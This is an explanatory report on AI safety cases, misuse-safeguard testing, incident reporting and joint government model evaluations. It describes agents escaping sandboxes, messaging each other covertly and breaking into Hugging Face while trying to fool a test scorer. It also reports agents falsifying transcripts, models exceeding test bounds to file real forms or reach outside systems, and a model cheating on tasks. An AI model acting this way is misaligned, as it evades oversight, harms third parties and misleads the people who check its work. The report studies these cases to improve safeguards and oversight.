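To decide whether a model is safe enough to release, a developer has to combine test results with assumptions about attackers and harm. A safety case is one way to do this. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of safety cases in Britain to the nuclear industry in 1965. Safety cases became much better known after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in July 1988.

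Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that offshore operators show the regulator how they had identified and controlled the major hazards of each installation. Regulations made this compulsory in 1992, so the operator became responsible for finding the dangers. Under the older approach, an operator could follow every detailed rule and still overlook a danger that the rules did not mention.

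A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. For a bridge, the claim might be that it can safely carry 40-tonne lorries, and the evidence might be a test with a 60-tonne load. The argument has to explain why one test on a summer day supports a claim about thousands of lorries in all weathers. Someone who disagrees can point to the step they doubt.

A safety case can also become a formality. In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case was only a few years old. The Nimrod Review, published by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009, found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the work as paperwork to confirm this, left many hazards unresolved and missed the design flaws that caused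 the fire.

AI developers could make the same mistake, because a company usually writes the safety case for a product it already wants to sell. An outside reviewer therefore has to check whether the developer looked for evidence that the model was unsafe.

### From test results to residual risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how the results of filter tests could be used in a safety case. A hypothetical developer has a model that could help beginners cause large-scale harm, and wants to show that safeguards keep the added risk below a fixed limit. A beginner is someone with little experience in the field and less than $30,000, so the case doesn't cover criminal organisations or states.

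Experts first write a set of harmful requests that an attacker would need answered. A red team, people paid to break the safeguards, then tries to get the model to answer them. The developer records how much time each member spends getting round the safeguards and how many requests the model fulfils. Clymer and colleagues measure time because attackers give up at some point, so a safeguard that only slows them down can still prevent harm.

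The safeguards also include account bans. A tester who kept getting banned would have less time to look for jailbreaks, so the developer doesn't enforce bans during the main test and adds a time penalty instead. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

The developer then calculates the yearly risk from the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success, as in the extortion example at the start. The chance of success is an average that depends on how long attackers persist and how likely they are to succeed after that much time. The developer calculates the risk three times: without the AI, with the AI unprotected, and with safeguards. In the third calculation, time spent evading safeguards brings an attacker no closer to success. The paper's formula for the world without the AI uses the success curve for the unprotected AI, apparently by mistake.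 Taken literally, the formula would imply that releasing a protected model can never add risk.

The paper doesn't give parameter values, so the numbers here are invented. There are 100 attempts a year, and each success does $10 million of damage. The red team finds that an attacker has to spend a month evading the safeguards for each month of useful help, so one who persists for six months makes three months of progress.

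| Attacker gives up after | Attempts per year | Chance without AI | Chance with unprotected AI | Chance with protected AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 6 months | 10 | 4% | 15% | 6% |
| **Successes per year** | | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| **Yearly risk** | | $7 million | $39 million | $12 million |

The unprotected model adds $32 million of risk a year, and the safeguards reduce this to $5 million. A developer whose limit is $6 million of added risk a year could therefore release the model. The calculation gives the residual risk in the same unit as the limit. The European Code and most company frameworks do not require this.

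The result is only as reliable as the claims behind it. The table lists the main ones, with the evidence Clymer and colleagues offer in their example.

| Claim | Evidence in the example |
|---|---|
| The model can raise the risk above the limit only through the route to harm that the developer studied | Experts' assessment of capability tests |
| The test requests represent what attackers would ask | Experts' assessment |
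| The tested safeguards are no stronger than the real ones | A comparison of the two systems |
| Testers are more capable than the attackers | Testers hired for skill, paid for success and holding no shares in the company |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Reasoning about its abilities, and earlier research |
| The developer will fix problems within a month | Its written policies |

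The safety case depends most on the claim that the test requests are representative. Clymer and colleagues call a representative dataset "core to the safety case's validity", but the evidence for this claim is expert opinion. Suppose a third of attackers could get what they need through ordinary-looking requests that the experts left out and the filters do not catch. Those attackers would face no delay, and the added risk would rise from $5 million to about $14 million a year, more than twice the limit. More red-team hours would not reveal the error, because the testers work only on the requests they are given.

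Clymer and colleagues suggest including tasks that are especially easy or similar to harmless ones. If testers cannot get even those answered, they probably cannot get the rest answered. This helps when there are few routes to harm, but it is less convincing for cyberattacks, where attackers have many possible routes and defenders make many of the same requests.

The claim that the model behaves the same in tests as in deployment may be the first to go out of date. The 2025 example relies partly on the view that language models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer cannot keep reusing that argument as its models become more capable.

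The case also covers what happens after release. The red team keeps working and buys or collects jailbreaks as attackers would, and the developer updates the risk estimate. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless, but the risk takes three months to exceed the limit because attackers need time to use the new help. A developer that reacts within a month would therefore be fast enough. That would be too slow for harms that take hours or days, a problem Clymer and colleagues leave open.

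They describe their risk calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Cautious assumptions can compensate for some of the uncertainty, but if every assumption is cautious, the developer may restrict a model that poses little risk.

### What the principles and the critics add

Three of the example's six authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models and safeguards. The example follows the five steps in the institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. The developer states which attackers and harms the safeguards must protect against, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to reassess them after release, and justifies its conclusion that all this is enough.

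Two countries that followed these steps would produce evidence in the same order, which would make gaps easier to spot. In the worked example, though, the developer sets its own risk limit.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method behind it. They cite a published example for cyberattacks that puts test results directly under a claim, with no argument connecting the two. In the bridge example, this would be like citing the 60-tonne test without explaining what it shows about winter. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case only confirms a decision that someone has already made.

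Their main complaint, as with AI testing in general, is that testing starts only once the model is finished. They also want each developer to maintain a safety case until it withdraws the product. Clymer and colleagues partly do this, because their testing continues after release. But their safety case begins with a finished model that already has the dangerous ability, so it doesn't address whether the developer could have avoided creating that ability. A stronger case would have to explain why filters were preferable to changing the training data.

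Some AI researchers have suggested turning successful safety cases into fixed rules. Feakins and colleagues object that a safety case is valuable because it adapts to the particular system, and they fear that rigid rules would stop it from adapting. This objection affects any plan for an international standard, but they do want industry standards for particular hazards. A standard could fix how to count attempts, grade answers and report refusals while leaving the overall argument to the developer.

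Feakins and colleagues discuss a critic of safety cases, Greenblatt, who thinks they have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The Nimrod case supports his worry. But a regulator that receives only evidence still has to decide what the evidence proves, and a written argument at least shows how the developer reached its conclusion.

### Mitigations that rest on opinion

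For most mitigations, nobody has published anything like the filter tests. Risto Uuk and colleagues therefore surveyed 76 experts in 2024 for their opinions on 27 measures against large-scale AI risks. Three measures had the support of more than 60% of the experts for each of four kinds of risk: incident reports combined with the sharing of security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release.

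This agreement does not show how much each measure reduces the risk. The three favoured measures are also hard to test the way a filter is tested, because they reduce risk only if somebody acts on what they reveal. An audit that finds a serious flaw achieves little if the company releases the model anyway.

Researchers at MIT collected 831 mitigations from 13 existing documents and sorted them into categories. Developers can use the list to find measures they have overlooked. But a measure's inclusion means only that somebody proposed it, so two companies that each adopt 100 of the 831 may reduce risk by very different amounts.

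Expert opinion is still useful where no test exists, and the most important claim in the filter safety case relies on it. A standard could require developers to label each estimate as measured or judged. Readers would then see that the hours of evasion in the example came from a test, while experts chose the requests.

### Safe design before guards

The ISO/IEC guide ranks safe design first among mitigations, then guards, then warnings. In a factory that uses a poisonous solvent, safe design would be replacing it with a harmless one, a guard would be an extractor fan, and a warning would be a sign. Most AI safeguards are guards. Clymer and colleagues distinguish between gating a capability (controlling access to it) and shaping it (changing what the model knows). Filters, refusal training and identity checks all gate capabilities, because the dangerous knowledge stays in the model. A usage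 policy is the AI counterpart of a warning sign, and someone planning an attack will ignore it.

Removing dangerous material from the training data comes closest to safe design. Ziosi and colleagues place it at the first of four levels of mitigation, which are the data, the model, the product around it and the wider world. A jailbreak cannot extract knowledge that the model never learned. Clymer and colleagues are less confident, because much dangerous knowledge also has legitimate uses, so removal may take out too much that is useful or leave too much that is dangerous. A user could also supply the missing information in a prompt. Feakins and colleagues want developers to eliminate hazards where they can, but accept that the training data is too large for complete removal to be practical.

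Developers can instead try to erase knowledge from a model after training, a method called unlearning. It is cheaper than training a new model, but Clymer and colleagues cite research showing that people can bypass current methods.

The effect of data cleaning is also harder to measure than the effect of a filter. A tester can simply switch a filter off, but testing data cleaning directly requires two models that differ only in their training data. Training the largest models twice would be extremely expensive, so researchers mostly have to experiment on smaller ones and judge whether the results carry over.

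The ranking matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A filter is a separate program, so a user can run the model without it. Users can also retrain the model to undo its refusal training, and the developer cannot ban their accounts or patch their copies. A low attack success rate on the developer's website therefore gives almost no information about the risk from the downloaded version.

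Clymer and colleagues limit their safety case to models that developers run on their own servers. A case for an open-weight model would have to rely on what the model cannot do, even after retraining, or on defences elsewhere. Their formula could still include such defences. For example, if hospitals fixed the software flaws that an attacker needed, the attack would be less likely to succeed whether or not the attacker's model had a filter.

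## The agent incidents of 2026

In the best-documented AI incident of 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test by OpenAI. An agent is a model that works through tasks on a computer by itself. Nobody was trying to misuse the agents, and OpenAI had never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. Filters are designed for a different situation, in which people try to misuse a released model.

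### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model finds and exploits software flaws. It had switched off the filters that block such work for customers, because they would have hidden what the model could do. OpenAI's August technical report describes the remaining protections. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to cut it off from the internet and other agents. A tool monitored the research network, and on-call staff responded to its alerts.

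All the sandboxes could reach one internal service, which supplied software packages. Agents began leaving each other messages on it, and they used previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. Their isolation from each other and their isolation from the internet both depended on that service, although the two had looked like separate protections.

Once online, the agents found login details that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's internal systems and copied private code. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied the agents' messages and reasoning. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages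 and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer checked how they had obtained an answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in gained them nothing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Removing impossible tasks might therefore have prevented much of the trouble. OpenAI now also trains its models to stop when a task is broken.

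The company had several earlier chances to intervene.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | The monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the test | Staff on call advised that they did not need to stop the test |
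| 5 July | The shared service had failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | The tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face had caught the intrusion itself. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the attack to its models about eight weeks after its staff had first seen agents get online.

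The monitoring tool raised an alert two weeks before the break-in, but the people who received the alert misjudged it. A test of the tool alone would have found that it worked, so a standard for monitoring would also have to test how people respond to alerts.

The account of these missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI. The company set the scope of METR's study, which left out OpenAI's own investigation and the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text. The researchers had six days on site and relied heavily on AI tools that they called "often-unreliable". METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that investigators would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview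 staff.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked the test, rebuilt the compromised systems and closed most of the research network's routes to the internet. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training should have no live internet access.

OpenAI also extended its automated monitors, which read an agent's reasoning and actions but had not covered the July test. They now cover all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports an estimate that monitoring adds 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored.

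OpenAI then replayed the July records through the new monitors. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors raised an alert about half an hour after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is weak evidence of how the monitors would perform in future incidents, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from this one.

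A new incident in September was a fairer test of the monitors. A model in training reached the live internet through a configuration mistake. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. One success is not enough to estimate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many escapes the monitors have missed.

### Failures before release

Similarly, Claude models got out of Anthropic cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off and into the real systems of outside organisations. Anadolu Agency reported in July that this happened to three organisations and that the tests dated back to April. METR is investigating these cases too, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

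*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a milder case that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

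Developers had assessed their safeguards mainly for public release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk processes to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases. The filter tests are no help when the developer has switched the filters off. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during internal use that the company's existing pre-release tests had missed. In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities.

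A measure of a safeguard therefore has to include how much of a model's activity the safeguard covers. Suppose a set of safeguards stops 99% of dangerous actions in the agent runs it covers, but the developer applies it to only 60% of runs. If all runs are equally risky, it stops about 59% of dangerous actions overall (0.99 × 0.6). The figure would be lower if the uncovered runs were hacking tests, where dangerous actions are more likely.

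The UK AI Security Institute tested agents with internet access on and filters off. The agents took unsanctioned actions on live systems in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 15%.

The institute's 8.2% rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because customers' agents work behind filters and other controls, and most of their tasks give them less reason to go out of bounds. After the July incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software that surround its released products. If the institute's rate also fell a hundredfold, it would be about 0.08%, or roughly 800 in every million runs, but nobody has shown that the reduction carries over to the institute's test. The 8.2% is a better guide to developers' own tests in which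 agents can reach the internet, since filters may be off there too.

### A safety case for training

Feakins and colleagues define safety cases in terms of a system's deployment. If a model can cause harm during training, it needs a safety case earlier. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers justify developing a system as well as deploying it.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that would move reinforcement learning towards this. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts:

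- **Alignment.** Developers check training tasks for faults and avoid rewarding a model for cheating.
- **Containment.** They attack their own sandboxes using partly trained versions of the model, and fix the gaps.
- **Monitoring.** They watch runs live, pause them automatically after a serious alert, and store records that nobody can alter.

METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Unalterable records would address this problem. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it is hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. By November it had introduced them, and it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

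A training safety case has to cover a model that does not exist yet. If agents attack a sandbox in 1,000 independent trials and never escape, the escape rate could still be 3 in 1,000, by the arithmetic used for aircraft software. The July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, and at that rate 60 out of 20,000 would escape. Even one escape may lead to others if that agent shares its method. The finished model will also be more capable than the versions that attacked the sandbox. OpenAI proposes repeating the attacks during training, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

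Outsiders have begun to check some of the claims. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four groups, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo will examine, for example, whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of groups but objects that they get less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

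Developers would also need a common rule for when a safety case is due. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's proposal that companies show that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. Capability would be measured mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next words of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and that they miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Two developers could therefore disagree about whether the same model had reached a given level.

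### Learning from near misses

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines.

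The FAA and NASA responded by starting the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

Voluntary incident reports reveal hazards but not how common they are. NASA warns against using the number of reports to measure how often incidents happen, because people choose whether to report. Aviation accident rates come instead from the accidents that operators must report and the number of hours flown.

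Nuclear regulators rate the severity of events on a common scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, introduced in 1990. It runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Officials consider the harm to people and the environment, the damage to barriers inside the plant, and how far the layers of protection failed, so an event can receive a rating even if it harmed nobody. A 1989 fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain counts as level 3 because it disabled safety systems, although it released no radioactivity. Ratings can also change as facts emerge. Japan raised its rating of the 2011 Fukushima accident from level 5 to level 7 within a month.

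If AI had a similar scale, OpenAI's discovery in late May would have received a rating, because a protection had failed even though no harm followed. Current reporting duties focus on events that have already caused harm.

| Scheme | What developers report | Time limit after discovery | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, such as deaths, disrupted infrastructure and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
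| California's SB 53 | Deaths or injuries from loss of control or stolen models, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency |
| OpenAI's voluntary framework | Misaligned behaviour that the company decides to disclose | Targets of 6 or 12 business days; none for complex cases | The public |

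The break-in at Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the European Code, if the AI Act covers models that escape from tests. It fits California's definition less well, because nobody was hurt and deception counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. The July agents were mostly trying to deceive a scorer.

The legal deadlines also start only when a developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring can comply fully and still report months after the event.

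### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI promised its framework in early September, after Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over part of a German wiki-style site to exchange messages. Reuters' sources said the company had known about this for weeks. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes OpenAI's denial that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

OpenAI published the framework on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six incident reports. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, any employee can flag a case, and the company then decides whether to publish it. The six-day target applies to cases ready to disclose, and the 12-day target applies to those that need a minor investigation.

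The first six reports took much longer. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates including 25 May, 9 July and 9 August, so disclosure took 114, 69 and 38 days. In one case, a model uploaded a file to the internet so it could cite the file as a source. This apparently happened in October 2025, so OpenAI took about seven months to find it and almost four more to disclose it.

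OpenAI warned that the reports do not reflect how often its models misbehave, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Calculating that rate would require a count of total use, such as the number of agent runs, and an estimate of what share of incidents the monitors catch. Suppose two companies each run a million agent tasks. The first company's monitors catch 80% of incidents and it reports 12, so the true number is about 15. The second company's monitors catch only 10% and it reports 4, so the true number is about 40. Someone who read only the reports would wrongly conclude that the second company had fewer incidents.

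A standard could require developers to publish how many runs they monitor and to measure the share of incidents their monitors catch by staging unexpected ones. OpenAI already monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and tests, so it should be able to report how many runs it monitors.

Employees who report problems have less protection than pilots who do. SB 53 forbids large developers from retaliating against staff who assess critical safety risks and report serious dangers. But under OpenAI's framework, reports go to the employer, which may suffer commercially if it publishes them. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, recounts that David Robinson, the lead writer of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October to criticise the industry's safety culture in public. A neutral recipient, as NASA is for pilots, would give staff another option.

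By early December 2026, no other developer appeared to have adopted OpenAI's framework, although Anthropic had published its own incident reports. OpenAI calls the framework a first step towards industry standards and promises to develop more objective criteria with other developers, standards bodies and regulators, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

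The US government has started on a separate system. In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put a Pentagon official in charge of designing the disclosure process. Hoefer reports that three federal agencies, including the standards institute NIST, then published voluntary practices for responding to incidents during training. If the disclosure process covers only harm that has already occurred, it will miss warnings like the one in late May.

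## Joint tests by national AI institutes

Governments can use incident reports to learn about a model's failures after they happen. Several governments have also set up institutes to test models' capabilities before failures occur. The test scores can also be used in risk estimates, such as those for AI-assisted cyberattacks. A common standard would work only if institutes in different countries got roughly the same score for the same model. Since late 2024, the institutes have tested some models together, partly to find out whether they get similar scores.

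### Repeatability, reproducibility and validity

If a post office weighs a parcel ten times on the same scale and gets almost the same weight each time, the measurement is repeatable. If a post office in another country, with its own scale and staff, gets the same weight, the measurement is also reproducible. A measurement is valid if it captures what its user wants to know. Weight is not a valid measure of whether the parcel fits through a letterbox, even if the two post offices agree on it.

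AI tests are not perfectly repeatable, because models usually generate text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. The institutes' shared guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), warns that answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, for example because of how the provider's computers group requests. Testers can reduce the effect by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. Reproducing another team's results is harder than repeating one's own, because each team uses its own software, prompts and scoring rules.

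A test can lack validity in two ways. It may not measure the ability it is meant to measure, as when a model solves hacking puzzles because its training data contained the answers. Or the result may not hold outside the test, as when a model solves the puzzles without having seen the answers but fails to break into a real company's network.

### The network and its change of name

According to its *Mission Statement* (2024), the International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They set out to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggest ways to minimise harm.

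In December 2025, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator. Governments may find this narrower purpose easier to agree on than limits on risk. But China is not a member, so the network's methods have no standing in one of the leading AI countries. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, a 2024 policy brief, proposed a formal role for AI safety institutes in setting standards.

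The table lists the network's first three joint exercises. In the second and third, other members helped to translate or to mark the answers, but the United States is not among the participants in either.

| Exercise | Who ran the models | Models | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, exam questions | English, plus 14 languages for the exam questions |
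| Second, February 2025 | Singapore; Australia and Japan repeated one language each | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts per language on crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaks | Ten |
| Third, July 2025: fraud and data leaks | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | Two unnamed models | 156 agent tasks per language | Nine |
| Third, July 2025: hacking | UK, EU, Australia | Two unnamed open models | 119 hacking puzzles | English |

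### One model, three scores

In the first exercise, each of the three institutes tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported these scores.

| Institute | School maths | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (89.9% before correction) | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7% |

Singapore's first maths score was 6.5 points below the American one, although both teams had given the model the same eight worked examples. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on the length of its output. The model's measured error rate then fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, although its maths ability had not improved.

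A gap of only 1.6 points remained between Britain and the United States, but the model made 44% more mistakes in the British test than in the American one. A difference of that size would matter for a safeguard that is supposed to fail very rarely.

The teams deliberately used different prompts in the reading test, which includes some questions that the passage doesn't answer, to check whether the model makes something up. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples. The Singaporean team added four examples. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions for this test. The American team's score was more than nine points above the British team's.

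None of the three scores is wrong. The British figure may be a better guide to what a casual user gets, and the American one to what a determined attacker could get by refining the prompt. Anyone writing a standard would have to choose which of the two to measure. The institutes recommended registering methods before a test, documenting every choice and reporting how scores vary across prompts. Only the American team ran the exam questions, so that part of the test provides no evidence about reproducibility.

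### The same answers, different markers

The second exercise examined whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. It covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the exercise, and Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

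Singapore produced the models' answers in all ten languages, and institutes with native speakers marked them. Australia and Japan also ran the tests in Mandarin and Japanese on slightly different computing set-ups. The exercise therefore mostly compared markers and languages, and only to a small extent laboratories.

A third AI model marked the same answers. It disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones, but on no more than 5% of those in four other languages. It often wrongly accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. On average, the human markers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but the report does not identify which model received which score.

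Translated prompts did not always test what their writers intended. One was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team marked the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016 and helping with the request was legal. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture, running every test several times, trying different AI markers and giving human markers clearer rules for borderline cases.

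### Agents that fail safely by accident

The third exercise moved from testing chat to testing agents. It added Hindi to the list of languages and dropped Cantonese and Malay. The European Commission announced the exercise in July 2025 (*AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025), and Seah, Zheng and colleagues report the results in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026).

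In the part on fraud and data leaks, agents worked with simulated tools, such as an email program that didn't send real emails. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but included a hidden instruction, which the agent would come across as it worked, to send someone's private data to a stranger. The two models behaved safely in about 46% and 23% of tasks.

One model seemed to protect sensitive information better in Farsi than in English. But it also failed to operate its tools more often in Farsi, so the Canadian team suspected that it was just worse at following hidden instructions. If so, the score reflected a lack of skill, and the model would become less safe in Farsi as its Farsi improved.

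Markers disagreed about what counts as safe, for example whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Even the English pass rate for one model differs between chapters, at 57.1% in the Canadian team's and 60% in the French team's, perhaps because the teams differed in how they handled tasks that nobody could judge. France also tried a different model and a new prompt for the AI marker, while South Korea varied temperature and model size. The advice from the exercise was to build realistic tools, agree beforehand on how to handle ambiguous tasks, and report each type of task separately.

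In the hacking part, three teams started from the same settings and then changed one setting at a time. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect overall. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process hardly helped either. In the main analysis, higher temperatures worsened one model's performance but not the other's. The summary of key findings switches the two models, apparently by mistake.

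The choice of puzzles affected the results most. With the standard prompt and a temperature of 1.0, the stronger model succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on one set, InterCode, and 10.5% on the other, Cybench. A government that saw only the InterCode figure would think the model much better at hacking than one that saw only the Cybench figure.

The two models solved 49% and 57% of the InterCode puzzles on some of their ten attempts but not on others, so their scores depend heavily on the scoring rule. If a model solves a puzzle 30% of the time, its average score on that puzzle is 30%, but its chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts is 97%. The second figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying.

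Some puzzles were faulty. The instructions for one puzzle gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. If every country used the same faulty puzzle, their results would agree and all be too low. Seah and colleagues advise testers to check that every task is solvable, try out settings on a few tasks first, and set text limits high enough that raising them further doesn't improve the score.

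### What the members have agreed

The network published a first list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced it in the United States. The fuller *Best Practice* document followed in July, when members met in Seoul.

It tells evaluators to define what they want to measure and explain why the chosen test measures it. They should keep complete logs and record the exact model version, the company serving it, the settings, and whether safeguards were on. They should also report the uncertainty and check AI graders against human ones. Scoring should always be the same for every model in a comparison, but prompts may differ if the aim is to find the most each model can do.

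Evaluators also have to refine prompts on different questions from those they use for the final score, or they may fit the prompt to the test. As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests reserving 20–30% of the questions for the final score, which would be 31 to 47 of the 156 fraud and data-leak tasks. A score of 50% on 40 tasks has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 65%, so this precaution is hard to apply to small tests.

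Two institutes could follow all this advice and still get different scores, because the document mostly requires them to record their choices rather than telling them what to choose. A reader could at least see why the scores differ. The document covers only automatically scored tests and leaves out attacks on safeguards, trials of human uplift, most problems specific to agents, and the interpretation of results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that members will next work on further practices, particularly for agents.

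### Eleven hours or more than 270

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026), not how long the model can keep working. If a model completes 80% of the tasks that take people two hours, 50% of those that take eight hours and 20% of those that take 32, its time horizon is eight hours.

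GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
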